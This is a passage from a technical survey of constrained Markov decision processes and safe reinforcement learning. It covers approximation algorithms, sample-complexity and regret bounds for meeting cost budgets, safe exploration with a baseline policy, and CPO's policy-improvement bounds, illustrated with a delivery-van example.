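But there may be exponentially many possible budgets, and dividing a budget among the next states is as hard as the knapsack problem. McMahan therefore rounds budgets up to multiples of a small unit $\ell$. The algorithm divides a budget among the next states one at a time and rounds the running total after each state. It also relaxes the limit slightly at every step so that rounding never rules out a safe choice.

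Let $W(b)$ be the highest reward of any safe policy of the permitted kind, deterministic or randomised. Since no safe choice has been lost, the returned policy earns at least $W(b)$. With $S$ states and $H$ steps, the excess cost is at most $\ell\,(1+(S+1)H)$. Setting $\ell=\varepsilon/(1+(S+1)H)$ gives

$$V^\pi\ge W(b),\qquad C^\pi\le b+\varepsilon.$$

For 20 states, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the unit is about 0.00024. The bound on running time is polynomial. With one constraint it grows as $H^7S^6/\varepsilon^3$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 8, compared with 64 for two constraints. The guarantee requires costs of moderate size and a fixed number of constraints. If the number of constraints grows with the problem, it is NP-hard to find even a policy that exceeds each budget by at most $\varepsilon$.

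When a constraint limits the chance of exceeding a budget $b$ to $\delta$, the algorithm relaxes both $b$ and $\delta$ by $\varepsilon$, so the chance that the total exceeds $b+\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta+\varepsilon$. With $\delta=\varepsilon=0.01$, the permitted chance of failure doubles from 1% to 2%.

### Making the relaxed policy safe

The policy that is guaranteed to earn at least $W(b)$ only has to meet the relaxed constraint, so it may be unsafe, and the guarantee gives no lower bound on the reward of a safe policy. Suppose the van must follow a deterministic policy, with a budget of 0.45 and $\varepsilon=0.05$. The fast route meets the relaxed constraint and earns 10. The best safe deterministic policy earns 4, and even with lotteries no safe policy earns more than 9.25.

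McMahan and Zhu allow a policy to exceed its budget by up to $\varepsilon$, so they plan with a budget of $b-\varepsilon$ to keep the cost at or below $b$. This guarantees a reward of only $W(b-\varepsilon)$. For randomised policies under a limit on expected cost, $W$ is concave, so this is close to $W(b)$ if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the safety margin of some known policy. For deterministic policies it may be far lower. With a budget of 0.5 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the van's guaranteed reward drops from 10 to 4.

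The cut does not lower the guaranteed reward if some best safe policy leaves at least $\varepsilon$ of the budget unused. With a budget of 0.2, the slow route leaves 0.1 unused, so any $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1 still guarantees the deterministic van a reward of 4. No cut is needed if every run must stay within a whole-number budget and all costs are whole numbers. Any run that exceeds the budget then does so by at least 1, so a relaxed policy with $\varepsilon=0.5$ is both safe and optimal.

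Designers can check how much reward the cut might have lost by running the algorithm with both budgets. The run with the full budget gives an upper bound on $W(b)$, and the run with the reduced budget gives a safe policy. The safe policy's reward is therefore below $W(b)$ by at most the difference between the two rewards. McMahan and Zhu made this comparison on knapsack problems with 10 to 50 steps, allowing an excess of 10% of the budget. The two rewards were close even in the worst of ten trials at each length. A run with 100 steps took about two seconds. They drew item values and weights at random, and did not design the problems to have large jumps.

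When the constraint limits the chance of failure, the designer has to reduce both the budget and the permitted probability $\delta$ by $\varepsilon$. This is impossible if $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\delta$, so keeping failures rare requires a very small $\varepsilon$ and a long computation.

### Relaxing the reward instead

With a single budget, there is a way to avoid the jumps. McMahan's 2024 scheme adds to each state the expected reward $v$ that the agent still has to earn. The agent chooses an action and a reward target $v_{s'}$ for each possible next state, subject to

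$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\ge v,$$

and minimises cost. The algorithm rounds the targets down, which makes them easier to meet and can only lower the minimum cost. It then picks the highest target that the agent can meet within the budget. The resulting deterministic policy satisfies

$$V^\pi\ge W(b)-\varepsilon,\qquad C^\pi\le b,$$

where $W(b)$ is the deterministic optimum. Rounding now affects rewards, in which the optimum is continuous. With a budget of 0.5 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the van is guaranteed at least 9.9.

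If no reward is negative, a variant of the scheme guarantees a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the reward earned by the best deterministic policy. The scheme also works when every run must stay within one budget. It cannot handle several budgets or a limit on the chance of exceeding a budget, because even finding a safe policy is NP-hard in those cases. Because the guarantee is relative to the best deterministic policy, it does not cover the reward lost by forbidding randomization.

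### Limits that apply after every history

Forbidding memory can reduce the reward as much as forbidding randomization. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, limit the expected cost from every point a run can reach, with a limit that depends on the current state. In their example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same third state. There it can take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or an action with no reward and no cost. The limit is 0 from one of the starting states and 1 everywhere else.

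A policy that depends only on the current state earns nothing. It can never take the rewarding action, even with a small probability, because the agent might have begun at the start where the limit on the chance of failure is 0. An agent that remembers where it started can take the action in the half of runs that begin at the other start, and earn $\gamma/2$.

Memory also makes the computation easier. Gan and Mandal prove that finding an approximately best memoryless policy is NP-hard, even if the policy may randomise and slightly exceed the limits. Their polynomial-time algorithm finds a policy with memory whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best and which exceeds each limit by at most $\delta$. The agent doesn't need to store its whole history, only a target for its remaining reward and cost, which it updates after every step.

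## Guarantees when the environment must be learned

Most of the methods so far require knowing the transition probabilities. An agent that has to estimate them from data is uncertain about both rewards and costs. If it misjudges a reward, it may pick a slightly worse policy. Uncertainty about costs reduces reward more, because the agent has to leave part of the budget unused in case its policy costs more than estimated. More data reduces this loss, so the theorems state how much data is enough for a given reward gap.

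### How sampling error becomes lost reward

Suppose the van's operator knows the reward of each route, and knows that waiting is free, but doesn't know how often each route breaks a parcel. The operator tests each route $n$ times. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, both observed breakage rates are within $e$ of the true ones with probability at least 95% if

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 80}{2e^2}\approx\frac{2.19}{e^2}.$$

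To stay within the budget, the operator has to plan as if each route cost $e$ more than observed. The table assumes that the observed rates happen to be exactly right:

| Allowance for error, $e$ | Tests per route | Reward of the cautious policy | Upper bound on the safe optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 220 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 880 | 4.75 | 6.25 |
| 0.025 | 3,500 | 5.13 | 5.88 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 5.35 | 5.65 |

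The cautious policy earns $15e$ less than 5.5, which is the optimal Lagrange multiplier times the allowance. Halving this loss takes four times as many tests. With a smaller Slater margin, the same allowance would reduce the reward more, as it did when parcels could break at the depot. The last column comes from planning as if each route's cost were $e$ lower than observed. It gives the operator an upper bound on the safe optimum from the data alone, so the reward gap is at most the difference between the last two columns.

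An operator who may exceed the budget slightly can avoid this loss of reward by choosing a policy with the observed rates and a budget of $0.2+e$. The best safe policy always meets that budget under the observed rates, so the chosen policy earns at least 5.5. Its true cost can exceed 0.2 by at most $2e$.

### Sample complexity and regret

One measure of how much data a method needs is its sample complexity, the number of samples after which it returns a policy with a reward gap of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the simplest setting, the samples come from a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses, so trying unsafe actions does no harm. The bounds below leave out constant and logarithmic factors, which can be large, so figures computed from them are only rough guides.

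Regret suits an agent that learns on the job. If it follows policy $\pi_t$ in episode $t$, its regret over $T$ episodes is the total reward that it gives up compared with the best safe policy:

$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^*-V^{\pi_t}\big).$$

Dividing by $T$ and rearranging gives a floor on the average reward:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}V^{\pi_t}=V^*-\frac{R}{T}.$$

An upper bound on $R$ therefore guarantees an average reward per episode of at least $V^*$ minus that bound divided by $T$. If the regret is at most $C\sqrt T$, the average gap is at most $C/\sqrt T$, which falls below $\varepsilon$ after $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If the agent then picks one of its $T$ policies uniformly at random, its expected reward equals the average over those policies, though the last policy alone may earn less.

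If every policy used during learning is safe, no term in the sum is negative, so a regret of 1,000 allows at most 500 episodes with a gap above 2. Unsafe episodes may earn more than the safe optimum, and their negative terms can cancel losses from other episodes. For example, a van that takes the fast route on 55% of trips and waits on the others earns 5.5 on average, so its regret is about zero, but its average cost is 0.275. Regret is therefore informative only when cost is limited separately.

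### The price of meeting the budget exactly

For a discounted CMDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, Vaswani and colleagues prove that these numbers of samples from a simulator are enough:

$$\text{relaxed: }\ \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},\qquad\qquad \text{strict: }\ \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The relaxed version lets the returned policy exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$. The strict version needs $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$ times as many samples, which is 100 times as many at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\zeta=1$. With 20 states, 5 actions and $\varepsilon=1$, the bounds are about 100,000 samples for the relaxed version and 10 million for the strict version. No policy in this problem can earn more than 10.

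The product $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ is the Slater margin per step. It lies between 0 and 1 because a discounted total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Whatever the discount factor, a per-step margin of 0.1 multiplies the number of samples needed for strict feasibility by 100, and a margin of 0.01 multiplies it by 10,000.

The factor comes from the accuracy that each task requires. If the learner samples every state-action pair $N$ times, its estimate of a policy's total reward or cost is off by about

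$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(1-\gamma)^3}}.$$

Under relaxed feasibility, the learner loosens the budget by $3\varepsilon/8$, which keeps the best safe policy among its candidates. An error of order $\varepsilon$ is then acceptable, and solving for $N$ gives the first bound. Under strict feasibility, the learner tightens the budget instead. Each unit of tightening can reduce the reward by up to about $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$, which is the limit on the Lagrange multiplier. The error must therefore be smaller by a factor of $(1-\gamma)\zeta$, and squaring this factor gives the second bound.

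The relaxed bound doesn't depend on $\zeta$, and it matches the best possible bound for unconstrained problems. Loosening the budget gives some policy a margin of order $\varepsilon$ even if no policy was strictly safe before. The Lagrange multiplier can still be as large as about $1/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon)$, which increases the computing time but affects the number of samples only logarithmically.

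The learner uses the same data to pick its policy and to evaluate it, so the policy may look good because of an error in the data. A bound that covers every possible policy would need more samples. Vaswani and colleagues instead restrict the Lagrange multiplier to a grid and add tiny random amounts to the rewards, so that each multiplier on the grid has a single policy that is best by a clear margin. They then need to control the errors of only a limited set of policies. The learner can estimate $\zeta$ to within a factor of two from another $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ samples, so it doesn't have to know $\zeta$ in advance.

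Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, state the effect with explicit constants. Let $f$ be the larger of two errors, one from solving a problem with a fixed multiplier and one from evaluating a policy's cost. Their method then guarantees:

| | Reward gap at most | Excess over the budget at most |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | $4f$ | $6f$ |
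| Strict feasibility, if $f\le\zeta/6$ | $16f/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$ | 0 |

At $\gamma=0.9$, $\zeta=1$ and $f=0.01$, the reward gap is at most 0.04 in the relaxed case and 1.6 in the strict case. To bring both the gap and any excess to the same $\varepsilon$, the strict version needs an $f$ about 27 times smaller. If $f$ shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the sample size, the strict version needs about 700 times as many samples, rather than 100. The gap figures are upper bounds, so the true ratio may be lower.

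The same paper covers problems with too many states to sample one by one. It assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in $k$ known features of the state and action. The bounds become $k^2/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ and $k^2/((1-\gamma)^6\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$, and their ratio is the same as before.

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the method of Vaswani and colleagues to $m$ constraints. Its bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to $m$ in the relaxed setting and $m^3$ in the strict setting. With three constraints, the relaxed bound is therefore 3 times as large as with one, and the strict bound is 27 times as large. The cubic growth may not be necessary, since the paper lists an earlier strict bound that grows only in proportion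 to $m$, although that bound depends more heavily on the discount factor.

### Why no method can avoid the extra samples

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that always meets the strict requirement needs at least as many samples as theirs, up to logarithmic factors. The proof covers discount factors close to 1 and small values of $\varepsilon$.

Their hard problem begins with a set of branches. At the end of each, the agent can enter a state that gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent leaves it, or take an alternative that gives no reward but helps to meet the constraint. Every action in a rewarding state has almost the same chance of keeping the agent there. In some versions of the problem, one action on one branch has a slightly higher chance. The difference changes the reward from staying by much less than $\varepsilon$, so a learner with no constraint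 could ignore it. But it also changes how much constraint value the agent collects there, and so how often the agent can enter the rewarding state and still meet the constraint. This changes the best safe reward by about $\varepsilon$.

The learner therefore has to find the unusual action if there is one, and it could be any of about $SA$ candidates. The chance of leaving a paying state is of order $1-\gamma$, and the unusual action changes it by about $(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'=(1-\gamma)\zeta\varepsilon$. Detecting a difference takes a number of samples of the order of the variance divided by the square of the difference:

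$$\frac{1-\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon'^2}=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Multiplying by $SA$ candidates gives the strict bound.

### Learning from whole episodes

A robot cannot jump to an arbitrary state to test an action. It has to get there first, and its choices determine which states it learns about. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that this makes surprisingly little difference. For episodes of $H$ steps, their method needs about

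$$\text{relaxed: }\ \frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\qquad \text{strict: }\ \frac{SAH^5}{\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. The ratio is $(H/\zeta)^2$, which again depends only on the Slater margin per step, $\zeta/H$. With 20 states, 5 actions, $H=10$ and $\zeta=\varepsilon=1$, the two numbers are 100,000 and 10 million episodes.

Both bounds can be improved by at most logarithmic factors. The relaxed bound matches the known minimum for problems without constraints. For the strict bound, Liu, Li and Yang adapt the lower bound for simulators to finite episodes. That lower bound also applies to online methods, because anyone with a simulator can run whole episodes in it.

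The relaxed result comes from the conversion of regret described above. Their method's regret is about $\sqrt{SAH^3T}$ once the optimisation error is small enough, so the average reward is at least

$$V^*-\sqrt{\frac{SAH^3}{T}},$$

and the gap reaches $\varepsilon$ after $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Under strict feasibility, they also cut the planning budget by $\Delta=\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$, which is 0.05 in the example. The cut adds at most $\Delta H/\zeta=\varepsilon/2$ to the reward gap. It also has to cover the errors in the estimated cost, which is why the method needs so many more episodes.

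Proofs for ordinary Markov decision processes do not directly apply to constrained ones. One of them requires the best policy to be at least as good as any other from every later state. This fails under a budget for the same reason that backward induction does. Liu, Li and Yang fix a Lagrange multiplier so that backward induction works again, and they restrict the multiplier to a grid, as Vaswani and colleagues do. They also re-estimate the transition probabilities only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which limits how many estimates the proof must cover.

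Only the final policy, which draws one of the training policies at random, is strictly safe. During training the agent deliberately underestimates costs so that it explores, and single episodes may exceed the budget. The paper measures constraint violation as a total over all episodes, in which episodes under budget offset those over it. A van that takes the fast route on two trips and waits on three has a total violation of zero, even though each fast trip exceeds the budget by 0.3.

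### Learning long-run averages

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study processes that never end, with rewards and costs averaged over time. With a simulator, their method needs about

$$\text{relaxed: }\ \frac{SA(B+h)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\qquad \text{strict: }\ \frac{SA(B+h)}{\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. Here $B$ limits the expected time before the process settles into states that it keeps revisiting, and $h$ limits how much the starting state can matter apart from its effect on the long-run average. Both limits must hold for every deterministic policy. The margin $\zeta$ is already an amount per step, so the ratio is simply $1/\zeta^2$, as the other two settings would suggest.

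Wei and colleagues prove that even a learner that chooses each sample based on earlier results needs at least $SAh/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$ samples. Their lower bound with $B+h$ in place of $h$ applies only to learners that sample every state-action pair equally often. A learner that concentrates on informative pairs might therefore need fewer samples when the settling time $B$ is the main difficulty. The upper bounds assume a limit on how much the discounted totals vary.

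Their method returns a policy that draws one deterministic policy at random at the start and follows it forever, so a run that draws a high-cost one may exceed the budget for the entire run.

### Staying safe in every episode

A stricter requirement is that, with high probability, the policy in every training episode has an expected cost within the budget. The agent then needs a strictly safe policy from the start, because it has no other way to choose a first policy that is sure to be safe. Let the margin $d$ be the budget minus a known upper bound on this baseline policy's expected cost.

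One approach is to pick a promising candidate, work out the highest cost $w$ that the data allow for it, and mix it with the baseline. Applying the repair formula to the apparent excess $w-b$, the agent uses the baseline with probability

$$\lambda=\frac{w-b}{w-b+d}.$$

Suppose the van's baseline is waiting, with a margin of $d=0.2$, and the candidate is the fast route. With no data, the fast route's cost could be as high as 1, so the van waits on 80% of trips and tests the fast route on the rest. Once the data rule out a cost above 0.6, the van waits on 67% of trips. As this upper bound approaches the true cost of 0.5, the share of trips spent waiting falls towards 60%. Exploration is much slower with a small margin. If the operator could prove only that waiting costs at most 0.19, then $d$ would be 0.01 and the van could initially test the fast route on only one trip in 81.

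The agent judges the candidate optimistically, by the lowest costs that the data allow, so the best safe policy always remains a possible choice. It sets the probability $\lambda$ using the highest costs that the data allow, so the mixture stays within the budget even if the candidate exceeds it.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave an early regret bound for this setting in 2021, with a method that keeps the two policies apart. Their OptPess-LP algorithm plays only the baseline until the upper estimate of the baseline's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. From then on, it considers every policy whose upper cost estimate is within the budget and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward. Its regret is about

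$$\frac{H^3\sqrt{S^3AT}}{d}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{\min(d,d^2)}.$$

This bound grows with $\sqrt T$, so the average gap per episode shrinks to zero, but slowly. With 20 states, 5 actions, $H=10$ and $d=1$, the bound guarantees nothing for about the first billion episodes, because it exceeds the largest possible regret, $10T$.

Bura and colleagues introduced the DOPE algorithm in 2022. Liu, Li and Yang give its regret as $\sqrt{S^2AH^6T}/d$, which is smaller than the main term above by a factor of $\sqrt S$. With 20 states, the same average gap therefore takes a twentieth as many episodes, considering only the main term. In 2025, Yu and colleagues improved the dependence on episode length with DOPE+.

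Stradi and colleagues allowed the rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The benchmark is then the single safe policy that would have earned the most over all $T$ episodes. Their S-OPS algorithm (2025) uses the mixing rule above. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, improve its guarantee and add a new algorithm, MA-OPS. They write $\rho$ for the Slater margin, which can be much larger than $d$. The table shows only how the bounds depend on $T$ and the margins, with an example for $T=1{,}000{,}000$, $d=0.01$ and $\rho=0.5$:

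| Method | Rewards | Regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (2021) | Same distribution throughout | $\sqrt T/d+1/\min(d,d^2)$ | 110,000 |
| DOPE (2022) | Same distribution throughout | $\sqrt T/d$ (main term) | 100,000 |
| DOPE+ (2025) | Same distribution throughout | $\sqrt T/d+1/d^2$ | 110,000 |
| S-OPS, first analysis (2025) | Can change arbitrarily | $\sqrt T/\min(d,d^2)$ | 10,000,000 |
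| S-OPS, new analysis (2026) | Can change arbitrarily | $\sqrt T/d$ | 100,000 |
| MA-OPS (2026) | Can change arbitrarily | $\sqrt T/\rho+1/(d\rho)$ | 2,200 |

The new analysis of S-OPS changes only the proof. If a candidate's apparent excess is $v=w-b$, the mixing rule implies that $\lambda d=(1-\lambda)v$, so the agent spends a share $\lambda=(1-\lambda)v/d$ of episodes on the baseline. The factor $1-\lambda$ is the chance that the agent runs the candidate and learns from it, so a large excess gets little weight when the agent rarely runs the candidate. These weighted excesses sum to order $\sqrt T$. The first analysis ignored the weights, so its bound has an additional factor of $1/d$.

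### Finding a safer baseline first

MA-OPS first searches for a better baseline. The agent doesn't know $\rho$, so it computes the largest margin any policy could have if costs were as low as the data allow. This optimistic estimate is at least $\rho$ as long as the confidence limits hold. The agent then computes a lower bound on the same policy's margin by assuming that costs are as high as the data allow. It stops searching when this lower bound, or the original baseline's margin $d$, reaches half of the optimistic estimate, because the corresponding policy then has a margin of at least $\rho/2$. Until then, it mixes the candidate policy with the original baseline to keep every episode of the search safe. For the remaining episodes, the agent runs S-OPS with the new baseline.

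If we ignore the number of states, the number of actions and the episode length, the search takes about $1/\rho^2$ runs of candidate policies. Allowing $1/d$ baseline episodes for each run gives a crude estimate of $1/(d\rho^2)$ baseline episodes. But the agent needs $1/d$ baseline episodes per run only when a candidate's apparent excess is large, and the excess shrinks as the data accumulate. Over $n$ runs the excesses add up to about $\sqrt n$, which is about $1/\rho$ by the end of the search. Dividing by $d$ gives about $1/(d\rho)$ baseline episodes.

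The length of the search doesn't depend on $T$, so a poor baseline causes a one-time loss instead of permanently slowing learning. This largely answers a question that Kitamura and colleagues had left open for algorithms that stay safe throughout learning, by showing that the main term of the regret doesn't have to grow with $1/d$ in problems with finitely many states and actions.

A second algorithm by Liu, Zhou and colleagues is for agents that start without a safe policy, and requires only the cost of some strictly safe policy. It plans with a safety margin that starts large and shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of episodes. Its total violation stays below a bound that doesn't depend on $T$, but early episodes may be unsafe. In this total, too, later episodes below the cost limit offset earlier ones above it.

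### What any safe learner must lose

Zuo and Stradi prove that both terms of the MA-OPS bound are unavoidable. For any algorithm that stays safe in every episode with high probability, whatever the problem, there is some problem on which its regret is at least of order

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho}.$$

The proof uses two pairs of one-step problems, each with three actions and a budget of 0.5. The two problems in a pair differ only in their costs, and the agent must be safe in both because it doesn't know which one it faces.

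In both problems of the first pair, the best action earns 1, while the baseline action and the action with the largest margin, $\rho$, each earn 0.5. The best action costs exactly 0.5 in the first problem and $0.5+1/(8\sqrt T)$ in the second. With $T=10{,}000$ the difference is 0.00125, a quarter of the typical error in an average of 10,000 observations, so the agent cannot reliably tell the problems apart. With $\rho=0.1$, staying safe in the second problem requires choosing the other actions at least 1.2% of the time in every episode. The agent must therefore do the same in the first problem, even though the best action is safe there. It loses about 62 in total reward here, and at least $\sqrt T/(32\rho)$ in general.

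To bring the average loss down to $\varepsilon$, the agent therefore needs on the order of $1/(\rho^2\varepsilon^2)$ episodes. The strict bound of Vaswani and colleagues depends on the Slater margin $\rho$ in the same way.

The second pair produces the one-time loss. The baseline earns nothing and costs $0.5-d$, while the other two actions each earn 1. One of them costs $0.5-\rho$ and the other $0.5+2\rho$, and the two problems swap these costs. A policy that is safe in both problems can give the two rewarding actions a total probability of at most

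$$\frac{2d}{\rho+2d}.$$

With $d=0.001$ and $\rho=0.1$, the agent can try one of them only about once in 51 episodes. Telling a cost of 0.4 from one of 0.7 takes perhaps ten or twenty tries, so the agent runs a baseline that earns nothing for several hundred episodes or more. In general, the number of tries grows with $1/\rho^2$ and the wait between them with $\rho/d$, so the total number of episodes grows with $1/(d\rho)$. The theorem guarantees a loss of at least $1/(1152\,d\rho)$, which is only about 9 here, so it establishes how the loss grows but gives little information about its actual size.

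Rewards stay constant in both pairs, so the lower bound applies to ordinary CMDPs as well as to those with changing rewards. It also suggests that testing the baseline more thoroughly before training can shorten the search, because the margin $d$ depends on what the designer can prove about the baseline, and more testing can raise it. A baseline that earns more also reduces the reward lost in each episode of the search. Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound for bandit problems, which Zuo and Stradi cite, shrinks as the baseline's reward rises.

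The match between the upper and lower bounds covers only $T$, $d$ and $\rho$. With $S$ states and $H$ steps, the upper bound for MA-OPS is about

$$\frac{H^3S\sqrt{AT}}{\rho}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{d\rho}.$$

For the example with 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and both margins equal to 1, this bound becomes informative after about 500 million episodes, half as many as for the 2021 bound. Most of those episodes come from the second term. The lower bound, which uses problems with a single step and three actions, doesn't rule out a much smaller number of episodes.

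## Guarantees relative to an existing policy

The learning guarantees in the previous section compare a policy with the safe optimum. Many practical methods instead start from an existing policy and guarantee only that the new one will earn no less, or not much less. If the old policy earns 4 and an update can lose at most 0.5, the new policy is guaranteed to earn at least 3.5. Its reward gap can grow by at most 0.5, but the old gap may already have been large.

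### The performance difference lemma

Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ under $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ the total if the agent takes action $a$ first. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ is the gain from taking $a$ once and then following $\pi$ again. The performance difference lemma, which earlier broke down the loss from wrong actions, compares any new policy $\pi'$ with the old one:

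$$V^{\pi'}-V^\pi=\sum_{s,a}x^{\pi'}(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

To prove it, follow a run of the new policy and add up the terms

$$\gamma^t\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)\big].$$

Every $V^\pi$ term cancels except the first, which leaves the run's total reward minus $V^\pi(s_0)$. The expected value of this difference is $V^{\pi'}-V^\pi$. Given $s_t$ and $a_t$, each bracket has expected value $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, so the expected value of the difference also equals the right-hand side of the lemma.

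The lemma weights states by how often the new policy visits them, but the learner only has data on the old policy's visits. Algorithms therefore use the old policy's visits as weights, which gives an estimate called a surrogate. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses surrogates that match the true reward and its gradient at the current policy, so they are accurate for small policy changes.

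The surrogate can be badly wrong for large policy changes. Suppose a van earns 0 on the main road, 1 on a mountain road with snow chains and −9 there without chains. The old policy takes the mountain road on 1% of trips and always fits chains. The new policy takes it on half of all trips and fits chains on half of those. The surrogate includes a gain of 0.49 from using the mountain road more often. It also includes a loss of 5 per mountain trip from the missing chains, but applies it only to the old policy's 1% of trips, so it predicts a net gain of 0.44. The reward falls by 2.01.

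### The bound behind CPO

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits the size of each update to keep this error small. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, bound the error in three steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign:

$$\varepsilon=\max_s\Big|\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A^\pi(s,a)\Big|.$$

Let $d^\pi(s)$ be the share of discounted time that the old policy spends in state $s$. Swapping the new shares for the old ones changes the sum in the lemma by at most

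$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^\pi(s)\big|.$$

The second step limits the difference in visits. The total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. If this distance is $\tau$ in some state, the change of policy diverts at most a fraction $\tau$ of the visits there to different next states. The diverted runs may stay apart from the others until the end. With $\bar\tau$ as the average distance over the old policy's visits, adding up these effects gives

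$$\sum_s\big|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^\pi(s)\big|\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\tau.$$

Finally, CPO limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies to a step size $\delta$. Pinsker's inequality converts this limit into $\bar\tau\le\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Together, the three steps limit the surrogate's error to $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

CPO picks the policy with the highest surrogate reward among those within the step size whose surrogate cost meets the budget. If the old policy is safe, it is one of the candidates and its surrogate gain is zero, so the chosen policy's surrogate gain cannot be negative. Therefore

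$$V^{\pi'}\ge V^\pi-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad C^{\pi'}\le b+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_C$ is the same quantity as $\varepsilon$ for the cost.

The second inequality allows the new policy to exceed the budget. If it does, the next update no longer starts from a safe policy and the proof of the reward bound fails. When no candidate within the step size meets the estimated budget, CPO takes a step that reduces cost without regard to reward.

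### How much loss the bound permits

The lemma alone gives a simpler bound. The expected advantage is never below $-\varepsilon$ in any state and the discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so no new policy can lose more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, however large the update. The table compares the two for rewards between 0 and 1 per step:

| γ | Highest possible total | CPO bound on the loss, δ = 0.01 | Bound from the lemma alone | CPO bound is lower if δ is below |
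|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 13ε | 10ε | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400ε | 100ε | 0.00005 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,600ε | 200ε | 0.00001 |

At $\gamma=0.99$, the CPO bound rules out a loss of the whole reward only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.07. The last row shows the settings from Achiam and colleagues' experiments, where the step size was about 800 times too large for their bound to improve on the simpler one. The CPO bound applies to one update at a time, so the permitted losses add up over a long training run.

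The cost bound is just as loose. For one of Achiam and colleagues' simulated robots, which had a cost budget of 10, the bound at the same settings permits a cost of $10+5{,}600\,\varepsilon_C$, although a cost of at most 1 per step can't add up to more than 200. In practice CPO did far better, and in the simplest tasks they found the cost settled almost exactly at its limit.

They also derived an update that never lowers the reward and never breaks the budget. It lowers the surrogate reward by a multiple of the square root of the divergence between the old and new policies, and raises the surrogate cost by another multiple. They didn't use it because the penalties are so steep for $\gamma$ near 1 that the steps might be tiny. For small changes, the predicted gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to the size of the change. If the penalty grows faster, the update may keep the old policy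 even when it is far from optimal.

The difficulty worsens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that the CPO lower bound on the change in reward then goes to minus infinity, even when multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to give an average per step. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) derives bounds that avoid this and converge to a bound for long-run average reward.

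Language models are often trained with $\gamma=1$, because only the finished answer earns a reward. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that the classical theory then allows no change from the old policy. The largest step for which the theory guarantees improvement is $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$, which is about 0.0013 at $\gamma=0.99$ and zero at $\gamma=1$. They point out that limiting the step size can still stabilise training, but the designer has to choose the limit by other means.

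### Limiting the highest cost in a run

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) limits the expected value of the highest single-step cost in a run, instead of the expected total cost. The method includes the highest cost so far in the state and counts only the amount by which each new cost exceeds it. If three steps have costs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the counted amounts are 0.2, 0 and 0.3, which add up to the maximum of 0.5. The expected maximum is therefore an ordinary expected total, and a similar bound applies.

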